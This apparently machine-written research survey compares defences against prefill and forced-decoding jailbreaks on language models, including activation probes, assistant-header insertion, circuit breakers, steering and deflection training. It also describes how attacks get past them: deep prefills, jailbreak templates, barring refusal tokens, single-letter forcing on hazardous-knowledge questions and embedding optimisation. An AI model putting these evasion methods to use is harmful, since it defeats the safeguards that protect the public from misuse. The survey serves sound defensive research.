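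## Can a monitor that reads activations stop a harmful answer part-way?

A monitor reads the model's activations while the model runs and, unlike circuit breakers and refusal training, does not change its weights. If a probe's score passes a threshold, the software around the model stops the answer and shows a refusal message. In tests, the best monitors stopped nearly all prefills of 500 tokens or more, while about half of those prefills got past prefix augmentation. Results depend heavily on where the probe reads, which can be the end of the user's request, each token of the answer, or a token that the software inserts into the answer for the check.

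Most of these probes are logistic regressions, which turn an activation h into a probability:

P(harmful) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If w · h + b is 3, the probability is 0.95, and if it is 0, the probability is 0.5. Calculating this takes only a few thousand multiplications, because the model has already computed the activations h. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives this low compute use as a main reason for interest in probes as misuse monitors. The usual alternative is a guard model, a second language model that has to process the whole text again.

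### Reading the end of the request

Kwon ran a probe at the last prompt token on harmful requests that the model refused until a prefill made it comply. The probe flagged all of them, with no false alarms on a set of everyday instructions.

A prefill can't change the probe's reading, so, as Kwon points out, the test shows only that the probe can tell plainly harmful requests from everyday ones. Any other classifier that reads only the request is also immune to prefills, including the guard models that companies already run on incoming text.

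A prompt-side monitor stops a prefill attack if and only if it would have flagged the same request without the prefill. Kwon's probe was partly fitted to AdvBench's style. When Kwon added a second source of harmful requests to the training data, the probe caught more unsafe requests with other wording, but its false alarm rate on harmless XSTest requests rose from 12% to 64%.

AdvBench requests scored 0.98 on average whether or not they contained trigger words from a fixed list, so the probe wasn't simply reacting to alarming words.

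### Why harm is clear in some prompts and not in others

*Any-Depth Alignment* reports that harmful and harmless cases are hard to separate at the end of the prompt, which is almost the opposite of Kwon's finding. The two studies used very different prompts. Kwon compared blunt requests with everyday instructions, while *Any-Depth Alignment* used real conversations from WildChat and prompts from WildJailbreak, where some harmless prompts imitate jailbreaks.

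In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) tested whether probes still detect the same harmful requests when the wording changes. The probes, one for each of three models, were trained only on plain harmful and harmless prompts. They flagged over 99% of AdvBench requests and about 95% of SorryBench requests. When Doda wrapped the SorryBench requests in jailbreak templates, which add role-play or other framing, detection fell to 86.9% on Mistral-7B, 72.2% on Llama-3.1-8B and 63.6% on OLMo3-7B.

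A lower threshold would catch more of these, but the probes already flagged 23% to 36% of harmless XSTest requests. Making the probe's hidden layer 16 times as wide raised detection by about 6 percentage points on Llama but lowered it by about 8 on OLMo3.

Kwon also attributes the disagreement to the wording of the prompts. But the disagreement may be smaller than it seems. The evidence in *Any-Depth Alignment* that activations are tangled at the end of the prompt is a two-dimensional map from one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Reducing thousands of dimensions to two can hide a boundary that a probe on the full activation would find.

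An attacker can combine the two methods. The prefill makes the model comply, so the disguise only has to get the request past the monitor.

### AlignTree

Some prompt-side monitors combine several measurements instead of relying on a single probe. *AlignTree* (Goren, Katz and Wolf, 2026) takes all its features from the prompt, although the paper describes the system as monitoring activations "during generation". One set of features is the last prompt token's activation along the refusal direction at every layer. The other comes from support vector machines, classifiers that can draw curved boundaries. Goren and colleagues train one for each layer at each of eight prompt positions (the first three tokens and the last five) and keep the most accurate.

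For Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, this means training 256 of these classifiers and keeping 16. Their outputs and the 32 refusal readings go into a random forest, a vote among 50 small decision trees. Goren and colleagues set the threshold to favor precision, so the system blocks a prompt only when its confidence is fairly high.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, AlignTree lowered the success rate of requests for malware from 91% to 4%, and of PAIR's rewritten requests from 51% to 6%. It was much less effective against prompts that tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, lowering their success rate from 50% to 41%. It added no refusals on four sets of common-sense and science questions, but such questions rarely resemble harmful requests, so this is an easy test of over-refusal.

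AlignTree's main experiments don't include prefills. A prefill couldn't change AlignTree's classification as long as the software reads the activations before the prefill. If the software instead treats the whole input as the prompt, a prefill could change the classification, because the last five tokens may be the attacker's.

### Reading every token of the answer

A monitor that reads activations during the answer can catch harm that the request concealed. As an alternative to their circuit breakers, Zou and colleagues used the same training data to train a linear probe and a small neural network to distinguish the activations of harmful answers from those of harmless text. The probe reads one layer (the 16th in Mistral-7B, the last in Llama-3-8B) at every token of the answer. If it flags any token, the software stops the answer and replaces it with a refusal.

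For a fair comparison, the thresholds were set to give about the same over-refusal rate on WildChat conversations as the circuit breakers, roughly 3.5% on Mistral and 6.2% on Llama-3. The table gives average attack success rates over five settings: plain requests, handwritten jailbreaks, two automated prompt attacks, and optimized input vectors.

| Model | No added defense | Linear probe | Neural network probe | Circuit breaker |
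|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 80.6% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.6% | 9.0% | 6.8% | 3.1% |

The probes did nearly as well as retraining the model, but none of the five settings tested was a prefill. The closest was the attack on input vectors, which pushes the model to begin its answer by agreeing. On Mistral, the neural network probe did slightly better than the circuit breaker against this attack (13.0% versus 15.7%). The probe also had an advantage, which Zou and colleagues acknowledge, because the attackers didn't know about it.

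A monitor doesn't have to check every token. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) tests a monitor that checks a random 20% of generation steps. At each of these steps, a safety-enhanced version of the model evaluates the answer so far, and generation stops if the result crosses a threshold. Checking during the answer worked substantially better than checking once at the end.

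However, *Any-Depth Alignment* found the harm signal clearer at inserted markers than at the answer's own tokens in every model family tested, so those tokens may be a poor place for a monitor to read. One likely reason is that the activation at a comma or a "the" mostly serves to predict the next word. Zou and colleagues' probes may get around this by reading hundreds of tokens and flagging the answer if any one of them shows harm.

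*Speculative Probing* (2026) also argues that a probe on the last token isn't always enough. Its monitor adds several learned vectors after the text, reads the activations there, and discards the vectors so they can't affect the answer.

### Putting the assistant header back

*Any-Depth Alignment* instead inserts the assistant header, a marker the model already knows, which normally comes just before its answer. During safety training, the model repeatedly had to start a refusal right after this header, so the activations there carry information about whether to refuse. If the header appears again halfway through an answer, its activations can reflect, through attention, both the request and the answer so far.

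The method has two versions, which start in the same way:

1. At regular intervals, the software pauses the answer and makes a temporary copy of the text so far. It reuses the attention data that the model has already stored, so the model doesn't have to process the text again.
2. It adds the assistant header to the end of the copy.

In the lookahead version, the model then writes up to 20 tokens after the header. If they contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the answer. If not, it discards the copy and continues the original. This version needs no training or access to activations.

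In the probe version, the model processes the header once without writing anything, and a logistic regression scores the activation at one of the header's tokens. For Llama-3.1-8B, it uses the layer 15 activation at the word "assistant". If the score is too high, the software stops the answer.

The researchers trained the probe on about 600,000 examples, which they got by cutting answers off at 500 tokens and taking a reading every 25 tokens. The probe was more than 99.5% accurate on separate validation examples. A check takes about 25 milliseconds whatever the length of the answer, while a guard model of similar size takes almost 500 milliseconds to read a 10,000-token answer.

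If the monitor checks activations every 25 tokens, up to 25 harmful tokens can reach the user before it stops the answer. When the answer starts with a prefill, a check immediately after the prefill can stop it before any new tokens reach the user.

### The deep-prefill test

Strong models rarely write long harmful answers, so the researchers needed another source of deep prefills. They fine-tuned a GPT model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service until it answered every harmful request in four standard sets. Its answers averaged more than 3,500 tokens, and the first 500 tokens of such an answer make a 500-token prefill.

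The table shows how often each defense refused or flagged these prefills on Gemma-2-9B. The guard model is IBM's Granite Guardian, the stronger of the two guard models compared.

| Defense | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Prefix augmentation | 58.1% | 56.0% | 47.0% | 61.3% |
| Header, lookahead | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% |
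| Header, probe | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 100.0% |
| Guard model | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% |

The probe also stayed near 100% on the other open-weight models and at depths of up to 2,500 tokens. The lookahead version depended more on the model's safety training and did worse on a distilled DeepSeek model, where the probe still worked.

A deep prefill is hard for the model to resist, but it gives a monitor plenty of evidence. After 500 tokens of explicit instructions, the text is plainly harmful, and the guard model, a separate classifier, can detect this from the text alone. The probe was only slightly more accurate here, so its main advantage is that it can run during the answer with little extra computation.

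A more serious concern is that the probe could have scored well partly by detecting the style of the jailbroken GPT that wrote the test prefills. The same GPT wrote the probe's harmful training examples, while the harmless ones came from WildChat and WildJailbreak.

Yang and colleagues ran a test that largely removes this concern. They generated new 500-token prefills with a different model, a version of Gemma-3-27B with its weights edited to remove refusal. They used the published probes for Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and used the published code to train new ones for two more recent models. A judge model scored only the text after the prefill. The table shows attack success rates on StrongREJECT, with their own defense, J-Anchor, for comparison.

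| Model | No defense | Header, lookahead | Header, probe | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 6.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 14.7% | 0.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 92.3% | 0.3% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

The probe clearly works on text from another writer, though 7% to 9% of attacks got past it on Gemma-4, depending on the request set. The lookahead version did better on Gemma-4, where almost no attacks succeeded, but worse on Qwen3-8B, where up to 32.7% did.

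A short prefill is just a phrase of agreement with nothing harmful in it, so the probe has to rely on the request and on whatever the model writes next. In Yang and colleagues' tests, the probe, checking every 25 tokens, still held short prefills to at most 0.6% on three of the models and 4.8% on Gemma-4.

### Claude Sonnet 4

*Any-Depth Alignment* also tested Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model that Anthropic released in May 2025. The model refused fewer than 25% of AdvBench requests after a 100-token prefill. With deeper prefills, its refusal rate fell to between 0% and about 15% on all four request sets. The lookahead version brought the refusal rate back to at least 90% at every depth.

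The researchers could only approximate the method because Anthropic's service exposes neither the activations nor the template's markers. After the prefill, they added a second assistant message containing only the word "assistant" and relied on the service to put a header before it.

This shows that Sonnet 4 could still refuse after a long harmful opening, but not that the header caused the refusal. Any break in the text might have helped, and Kwon found in a small model that even an irrelevant disturbance at the start of an answer could restore refusal. Sending a different word in the extra message would have been a useful control.

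### How false alarms add up

Each check is another chance to stop a harmless answer. If a check has a false-alarm rate p and an answer gets n independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A monitor that checks a 500-token answer every 25 tokens makes 20 checks. If each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, independent of the others, the monitor would cut off 1 − 0.999²⁰, or about 2%, of harmless answers. For a service that gives a million harmless answers of this length a day, that is about 20,000 answers. Checking every token at the same false-alarm rate would cut off 39% of harmless answers. Getting back to 2% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.004% per token.

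A monitor's successive checks are correlated because neighboring readings come from almost the same text. A harmless answer that passes one check will probably pass the next, so false alarms usually accumulate more slowly than they would if the checks were independent.

False alarms can still accumulate when a monitor checks many tokens. Doda found that in the jailbreaks his probes missed, the harm signal was often visible earlier in the prompt. Wherever he could locate the original request inside a missed jailbreak, the probe flagged it there. But taking the highest score over all prompt tokens flagged every harmless XSTest request as well as every jailbreak. A model of how activations change over the prompt flagged at least 97% of the jailbreaks and 6% to 15% of the harmless requests, though Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool, not a finished defense.

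Developers should set the threshold on whole conversations, as Zou and colleagues did, rather than on single readings. Averaging scores over several tokens should also help, so that one stray reading can't end an answer.

In the original tests on Gemma-2-9B, the header probe raised very few false alarms, stopping 0.4% of XSTest answers and at most 1.8% of answers on seven sets of ordinary mathematics, coding and knowledge questions. Yang and colleagues got much more mixed results. The table compares each undefended model with the same model using the header probe. Two judges, WildGuard and DeepSeek-Flash, decided whether an answer was a refusal.

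| Model | XSTest refusals, WildGuard | XSTest refusals, DeepSeek-Flash | GSM8K accuracy | MATH500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% → 8.4% | 6.8% → 6.8% | 84% → 84% | 53% → 53% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.0% → 21.2% | 2.8% → 3.2% | 94% → 91% | 87% → 86% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 6.0% → 40.8% | 4.4% → 4.8% | 94% → 86% | 92% → 80% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 12.0% → 60.4% | 9.2% → 12.8% | 94% → 85% | 90% → 87% |

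On Gemma-4, the over-refusal rate is 60.4% or 12.8%, depending on the judge. I suspect the judges disagree about answers that the monitor cut off part-way. One judge, DeepSeek-Flash, is instructed not to count an answer as a refusal if the model genuinely tried to help, so the first half of a useful answer would not count as a refusal, even though getting only half would be a nuisance for the user.

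The mathematics scores support this reading. The probe can lower accuracy only by stopping answers, so it must have interrupted some harmless solutions on three of the four models. With only 100 problems in each set, a drop of one to three points is uninformative, but drops of 8 to 12 points are harder to attribute to chance.

The two models whose accuracy dropped most on either set are the two for which Yang and colleagues trained new probes, so better tuning might remove much of the problem.

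### Does the monitor survive fine-tuning?

Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task after its safety training, which can weaken its refusals even when the new data are harmless. *Any-Depth Alignment* reports results for Gemma-2-9B fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. After only 50 training steps, the refusal rate of the prefix-augmented version fell from 90% to 10% on 100-token prefills. The header probe, without retraining, still flagged more than 99% of the prefills after 1,000 steps.

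Fine-tuning on harmful answers did more damage. The probe then flagged about 90% of the prefills on Gemma-2-9B and nearly 100% on Llama-2-7B.

These results support the claim of robustness for deep prefills, but not for all attacks. Before fine-tuning, AutoDAN, which searches for a readable jailbreak prompt, succeeded 2% of the time against Gemma-2-9B with the probe. After 500 steps of fine-tuning on the harmless Alpaca data, it succeeded 50% of the time. Switching off the fine-tuning during the checks lowered this only to 38%. On Llama-2-7B, the attack's success rate stayed at 4% or below. Deep prefills are probably easier to recognize, even after the activations have shifted, because they supply explicit harmful text from the start.

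### When a monitor triggers steering

A monitor can also change the model's activations instead of ending the answer. Some systems of this kind add a push toward refusal only when the current activation looks unlike those of harmless requests. CAST compares the activation with a reference direction, and AlphaSteer uses a learned correction:

h′ = h + λΔPh

P is a matrix that maps typical harmless activations to almost zero, Δ turns what remains into a push toward refusal, and λ sets the strength of that push. For a harmless request, Ph is close to zero, so the activation barely changes.

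Mitra (2026) argues in *Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* that this design has a built-in weakness. If a defense decides whether to intervene by measuring how closely an activation at a single layer matches a harmless reference, it will miss any attack that brings the activation inside that reference. For AlphaSteer, Ph would be zero, so it would apply no correction. Checking again at every token doesn't help while the activations still look harmless.

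In a notice added to the paper in November 2026, Mitra wrote that errors in the evaluation code leave its empirical results unsupported, including those about prefills and about a response-side monitor the paper proposed. According to the notice, the theoretical argument still stands because it doesn't depend on the experiments.

That is right about the general statement, since a detector almost by definition misses whatever looks harmless to it. But whether a prefill makes activations look harmless is an empirical question, and Mitra answers it using the experiments that the notice withdraws.

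Yang and colleagues provide separate evidence that such systems do badly. On StrongREJECT, 500-token prefills succeeded 78% to 93% of the time against CAST and 86% to 94% against AlphaSteer, compared with 90% to 92% against the undefended models. These results fit Mitra's argument but don't confirm the mechanism, because the steering may have switched on but been too weak.

Mitra also classes defenses that read the end of the prompt as blind. For prefills, this can be true only if "the prompt" includes the attacker's opening. J-Anchor also compares its signals with their average for harmless prompts, but it takes its triggering reading before the prefill begins. It stopped nearly all the deep prefills on three of the four models.

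## What is left when the attacker controls every step of decoding?

After a prefill ends, the model chooses its own words, but an attacker who runs the model on their own machine can keep interfering. At any step, they can bar some tokens, such as those that begin a refusal, or allow only a few. This changes which token the program may pick, but not the probabilities the model computes for that step. Forced decoding therefore defeats a defense that depends on the model producing particular words, but it can't extract knowledge that the probabilities don't contain.

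### What forcing can gain

If an attacker forces a model to write out dangerous instructions word for word, the output is harmful, but the attacker already had all of it. The attacker gains new information only where the forcing leaves some of the text to the model, because that information has to come from the model's own probabilities.

Information theory measures the model's choice in bits. One bit is enough to answer a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely. If the attacker lets the model choose from k tokens at some step, that choice carries at most log₂ k bits, which is zero when k is 1. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses the same limit to calculate how many queries an attacker needs to copy part of a model.

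Take a question with four equally likely answers, and an attacker who allows only the letters A, B, C and D. The reply carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and it carries that much only if the model is always right. If the model picks the correct letter with probability p and spreads its errors evenly, the information is

I = 2 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/3)

At 75% accuracy, this comes to 0.79 bits per question. At 25%, which is chance, it comes to zero.

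Longer answers can carry much more information. If the attacker allows two tokens at each of 20 steps, the answer can carry up to 20 bits, enough to pick out one of about a million possibilities. Barring only refusal words restricts the output far less. Llama-3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so each step could carry up to 17 bits, and removing a few hundred tokens barely changes that. Real text carries much less per token because most words are fairly predictable. An attacker who only bars refusals can therefore get a full set of instructions without first having to think of the possible answers, as multiple-choice questions require.

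Someone running the model locally can also read its token probabilities. These show how confident the model is, though the answer to a single four-way question still can't reveal more than two bits. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) measured how much such signals help attackers, using seven models and three kinds of attack, including jailbreaks. Attackers needed about a thousand queries to succeed when they saw only the answer's tokens, and about a hundred when they also saw the tokens' scores. Those attackers were searching for a prompt that worked, so the figures don't measure how much a forced answer reveals.

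### Why barring refusals defeats refusal training

When the attacker allows only a set A of tokens, the probability of each allowed token y becomes

P′(y) = P(y) / (sum of P(z) over all z in A)

This multiplies the probabilities of all allowed tokens by the same factor, so the ratios between them stay the same.

Suppose a model refuses a multiple-choice question with probability 0.95, and the letters A to D have probabilities 0.03, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005. If the attacker allows only the letters, these become 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. Now suppose further training makes each letter a hundred times less likely and raises the probability of refusal to 0.9995. The model looks much safer, but the forced probabilities are still 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

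A defense helps here only if it changes the ratios between the letters' probabilities. If it gave each letter a probability of 0.0125, the forced choice would be a random guess and the attacker would learn nothing. Circuit breakers could have this effect because they scramble the activations from which the model computes all its probabilities. Training on refusals can also change the ratios, but its basic goal doesn't require it to.

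### Which defenses still run

An operator can leave out a defense in the serving software, which passes requests to the model and returns its answers, but a defense in the weights runs whenever the model runs.

| Defense | Where it lives | When the attacker runs the model | When the attacker bars refusal words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | Weights | Still runs | Can still spoil the answer |
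| Prefix augmentation | Weights | Still runs | Loses its main effect |
| Refusal training with altered activations | Weights | Still runs | Loses its main effect |
| Activation monitors | Serving software | Attacker can leave it out | Can still stop the answer on a hosted service |
| Header insertion | Serving software | Attacker can leave it out | Can still stop the answer on a hosted service |

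On a hosted service, a caller's output schema restricts the model's tokens but not the software around the model, so a monitor can end an answer even when the schema leaves no room for a refusal. The lookahead version of header insertion requires the model to write a refusal in a temporary copy of the conversation, and it would fail if the software applied the caller's schema to that copy too. A monitor that checks every 25 tokens would never reach its first check on a one-letter answer. It would have to read the request or the letter itself.

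Researchers have tested very few defended models against an attacker with this much control. They have barred refusal words throughout the answer in tests of four defended models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They have tested output grammars, which restrict the form of the whole answer, on one circuit-breaker model with 8 billion. DeepRefusal, ReFAT, fail-closed training and latent adversarial training (LAT) seem to have no published tests of either kind. There is somewhat more evidence on milder forms of forcing.

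### Forced function calls

AI agents act by calling functions, such as one that sends an email. Some services let the caller choose which function the model must call. This works like a short prefill because it fixes the function's name and leaves the model to write the rest of the call.

Zou and colleagues tested forced calls on Llama-3-8B with 100 requests for harmful actions, including cybercrime, fraud and harassment. Rerouting reduced the rate of harmful compliance by 84% and 83% compared with their baselines. The model also kept its score on a standard test of harmless function calls.

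This is encouraging, but the attacker controlled only the start of the answer. Zou and colleagues had also added harmful and harmless function calls to the training data, so the result doesn't show that a circuit breaker trained only on conversations would protect an agent.

The information argument also doesn't fully cover function calls. An attacker learns nothing new from a call they wrote in full, but the call can still do harm if the agent has permissions the attacker lacks, such as access to someone else's mailbox. Changing the model can't prevent this, because the model's probabilities have no influence on a fully forced call. The operator has to check the call before running it.

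### Forced single-letter answers

Telling a model to answer with one letter can suppress refusal, even though the model is still free to refuse. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B using WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber attacks.

They first removed the answer options and asked each question eight or ten times. Llama refused about 10% of the time and Qwen about 1%. When given the options and told to answer with only a letter, the models almost never refused, even on questions that Llama had refused most of the time without the options. They also answered those questions correctly about as often as the others.

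To find out what caused the change, Epifantsev and colleagues varied the prompt on 154 questions that Llama had mostly refused in open-ended form. They measured refusal by the probability that the first word of the answer would be "I", which began 99.5% of Llama's refusals and 1.7% of its other answers. Telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left this probability between 0.34 and 0.52. Adding an instruction to give only a letter lowered it from about 0.5 to about 0.05 and raised the probability of the correct letter to about 0.75.

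The 0.75 is an overestimate of Llama's knowledge, because Llama had already answered all 154 questions correctly in multiple-choice form. The drop in refusal is more reliable, since it also appeared on questions Llama had answered wrongly.

The instruction is part of the prompt, so unlike a prefill, it can weaken the refusal signal before the answer starts, and it seems to have done so in Llama. For questions that the model mostly refused, the cosine similarity between the layer 11 activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in open-ended form but about 0.035 in multiple-choice form, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

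Epifantsev and colleagues also argue that choosing a letter competes with refusing. When they switched off the ten attention heads that most favored the answer letters, the probability of the correct letter fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the probability of refusal rose from less than 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This supports their argument, but 0.05 is far below the 0.5 without the instruction, so those heads account for only a small part of the suppression. In Qwen, refusal didn't return at all.

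Neither model had an added defense, and an instruction is weaker than a decoding constraint. Still, the study shows that the letters' probabilities can remain informative after ordinary safety training, even on questions that a model would refuse to answer openly. An attacker who restricts the output to the letters can read that information directly.

### Can a defense spoil the letters?

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that circuit breakers can reduce what a forced choice reveals. The team trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on data without documents about dangerous biology. They then gave some of the models circuit breakers aimed at the same knowledge. None of the models had chat training, so refusals couldn't distort the results.

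Many WMDP questions are easy to guess, and the longest answer is correct 46% of the time. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 biology questions that three other models had failed to answer from the options alone. The undefended model scored 43%, and the models trained on filtered data scored about 35%. Circuit breakers did slightly better than filtering. If errors are spread evenly across the wrong options, 43% accuracy gives the attacker about 0.11 bits of information per question, and 35% gives about 0.04.

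In another test, O'Brien and colleagues hid the options, forced the model through the text of each answer in turn, and compared the probabilities. The undefended model's accuracy was 36%. Filtering lowered it to about 25%, which is chance, and circuit breakers lowered it slightly less.

Circuit breakers had one clear advantage. They mostly stopped filtered models from using a passage in the prompt that contained the answer, which filtering alone didn't do. An attacker would gain little from such a prompt, since the passage already gives the answer. But the result shows that rerouting can disrupt how a model uses harmful text in its context, which a defense against deep prefills must also do.

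An older unlearning method, CUT, went further on WMDP, the standard multiple-choice test. *The WMDP Benchmark*, from the Center for AI Safety, reports that CUT reduced accuracy to chance, so an attacker who forces the model to answer with a letter learns nothing about which answer is correct. General knowledge scores were almost unchanged.

Rerouting doesn't always protect single-token answers. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) edited the activations of a published circuit-breaker model and recovered 89% of its lost forced-choice accuracy, though its free text stayed largely incoherent. They suggest that rerouting corrupts longer generation, and that a one-token answer ends before this happens. But the same edits recovered nothing on a circuit-breaker model they had trained themselves, so the protection seems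 to depend on how the model was trained.

Zou and colleagues trained their Llama-3 circuit breaker on harmful answers without the requests that prompted them. When an attacker forces the model to output an answer letter directly after a question, the model has not yet processed any harmful answer, so this circuit breaker might have little effect. Testing it on WMDP would be an easy way to find out.

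### Answers that stay harmless without refusing

An attacker who wants more than a single letter of output can let the model write freely but suppress refusal words at every step. In *Strategic Deflection*, Rachidy, Hmamouche and colleagues (2025) combined this with a short compliant opening and tested it on the 520 AdvBench requests. The combined attack succeeded 89% to 95% of the time against three ordinary chat models.

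The Strategic Deflection defense trains the model to give a harmless answer on a related subject. For example, if someone asks how to steal from a museum, the model explains how museums protect their collections. The defense works at the level of output tokens, like prefix augmentation, but it doesn't need refusal words.

To build the training data, Rachidy and colleagues took 100 harmful instructions and had GPT-4o rewrite each as a harmless question on the same subject. Mistral-7B then answered both versions, starting with one of 34 compliant openings. This gave 3,400 pairs of answers, of which they used 85% for training. For a harmful instruction x, with harmless answer y⁺ and harmful answer y⁻, the loss is

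L = −log σ(β[log P(y⁺ | x) − log P(y⁻ | x)]) − λ log P(y⁺ | x)

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), and β and λ are constants. The first term rewards the model for assigning a higher probability to the harmless answer than to the harmful one. Both answers have the same opening, so by the chain rule the opening's probability cancels out of the difference. This term therefore trains only what comes after the opening. The second term raises the harmless answer's absolute probability.

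The table shows how often the attack succeeded, as judged by Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Model | No added defense | Prefix augmentation | Strategic Deflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.6% | 59.4% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 89.3% | not tested | 8.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 94.7% | not tested | 13.1% |

Prefix augmentation did far worse here than against ordinary short prefills, which succeeded less than 5% of the time in Qi and colleagues' tests of the same model. We would expect this if the defense relies mainly on refusal words. It still gave some protection, perhaps because the model refused in ways that weren't on the attacker's list, or because the training also made harmful continuations less likely relative to harmless ones.

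The loss function matters a great deal. When Rachidy and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on the same pairs with DPO, the attack still succeeded 72.6% of the time. Standard DPO has no equivalent of the second term, so it can widen the gap between the two answers by making the harmful one less likely, without making the harmless one likely enough for the model to write. That may explain the difference, though the experiment didn't isolate this term.

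The training didn't reduce refusals much when nobody interfered with decoding. The models still refused 86% to 98% of plain harmful requests and gave harmful answers to at most 1.5%. Their scores on knowledge and mathematics tests changed by no more than two points, although each test had only 100 questions.

Rachidy and colleagues didn't test harmless requests that sound harmful. This gap is important because a deflection could be worse than a refusal for an honest user, who might not notice that the model has answered a different question.

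The attack also used only one opening, similar to those in the training data. A deep prefill that already contains harmful details would leave less room to change the subject, and the results don't show whether deflection would still work against one.

Rachidy and colleagues didn't compare their method with circuit breakers, which also don't need refusal words. Circuit breakers reduced the attack success rate when the attacker only constrained the output with a grammar, but not reliably when the attacker also disguised the request.

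## Do the defenses hold against attackers who know them or can reach the activations?

The defenses mostly fail once an attacker can change the model's activations or weights. A better-tuned attack on the model's input vectors broke circuit breakers on every request, and ordinary fine-tuning removes them. There is much less evidence about attackers who can only write the opening words of the response, because researchers have tested most defenses with one kind of prefill.

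### Why tests with fixed attacks overstate a defense

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker designs after learning how the defense works, and it calls attempting such an attack a necessary part of proposing any defense. The paper is about image classifiers, which attackers fool by slightly changing an image's pixels.

Fixed attacks are a weak test because researchers developed them against earlier defenses. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that such an attack, run at its default settings, may fail against a new defense even if the defense is no more secure. For example, many attacks follow the model's gradients, which show how a small change to the input would change the output. A defense can make the gradients useless to the attack, which is called gradient masking, without reducing the number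 of harmful inputs. An attacker who searches another way will still find them.

Trying adaptive attacks on a defense may not be enough to show that it holds. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defenses whose designers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked against all thirteen. They conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each attack must be tuned to the defense it targets.

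*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* suggests running many attacks and scoring each image by the attack that did best on it. If one attack fools a classifier on half of the images and another fools it on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can use both succeeds on every image.

### Attacks on the input vectors

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, tested Zou and colleagues' models against attacks on embeddings, the vectors that a language model turns tokens into before processing a text. An attacker who has the weights can adjust these vectors directly, by numerical optimization, until the model complies. The resulting vectors needn't correspond to any real words.

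Zou and colleagues tested an attack of this kind and reported low success rates. Schwinn and Geisler doubted the figures because in other fields such attacks normally succeed every time if nothing limits the size of the change. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to its settings. They improved its search method and starting point, then counted a request as broken if any of 20 outputs was harmful.

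| Attack on input embeddings | Mistral-7B with circuit breaker | Llama-3-8B with circuit breaker |
|---|---|---|
| Original version | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Improved search | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| Improved search, any of 20 outputs | 100% | 100% |

Schwinn and Geisler's attack also succeeded every time against three models without circuit breakers, including Llama-2-7B-Chat, so the weakness isn't peculiar to this defense. They call the access the attack requires unrealistic for a company's hosted model, whose callers can only send text, but open-weight models allow it.

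The result refutes the claim that circuit breakers withstand attacks on embeddings. They may still slow these attacks or increase the computation required, but the attack success rate reaches 100% on every model, so it can't be used to measure that difference. Comparing the computation needed to break each model would.

It's also unclear how useful the harmful answers were. Schwinn and Geisler used the HarmBench classifier, which Simko and colleagues later found to be far more lenient than StrongREJECT on this type of attack. A manual check of 20 outputs found only one false positive. But Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ran a version of the attack in *TamperBench*, scored it with StrongREJECT, and found that it raised harm only mildly in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

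Schwinn and Geisler mention that other testers also got past circuit breakers with handwritten jailbreaks. These jailbreaks don't require access to the embeddings, so they would also matter for hosted models.

### What it means to count any success

A single-output success rate of about 50% could mean that the attack works half the time on every request, or that it works every time on half of the requests. More tries help only in the first case, where 20 independent tries would almost certainly produce a success. In the second case, the success rate would stay at 50% however often the attacker tried.

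The rise to 100% therefore shows that the circuit breakers didn't reliably protect any group of requests. This holds even though the 20 outputs weren't independent, since they came from successive stages of the attack.

Any-success counting is fairer when the attacker can recognize a success. When a circuit breaker works, the output is usually gibberish, which anyone can discard, so the higher figure seems more realistic for this defense. It is less realistic when failed outputs look plausible, because an attacker who can't tell correct instructions from wrong ones gains less from having 20 versions.

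Judge errors also add up across outputs. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success among 20 harmless outputs is 33%.

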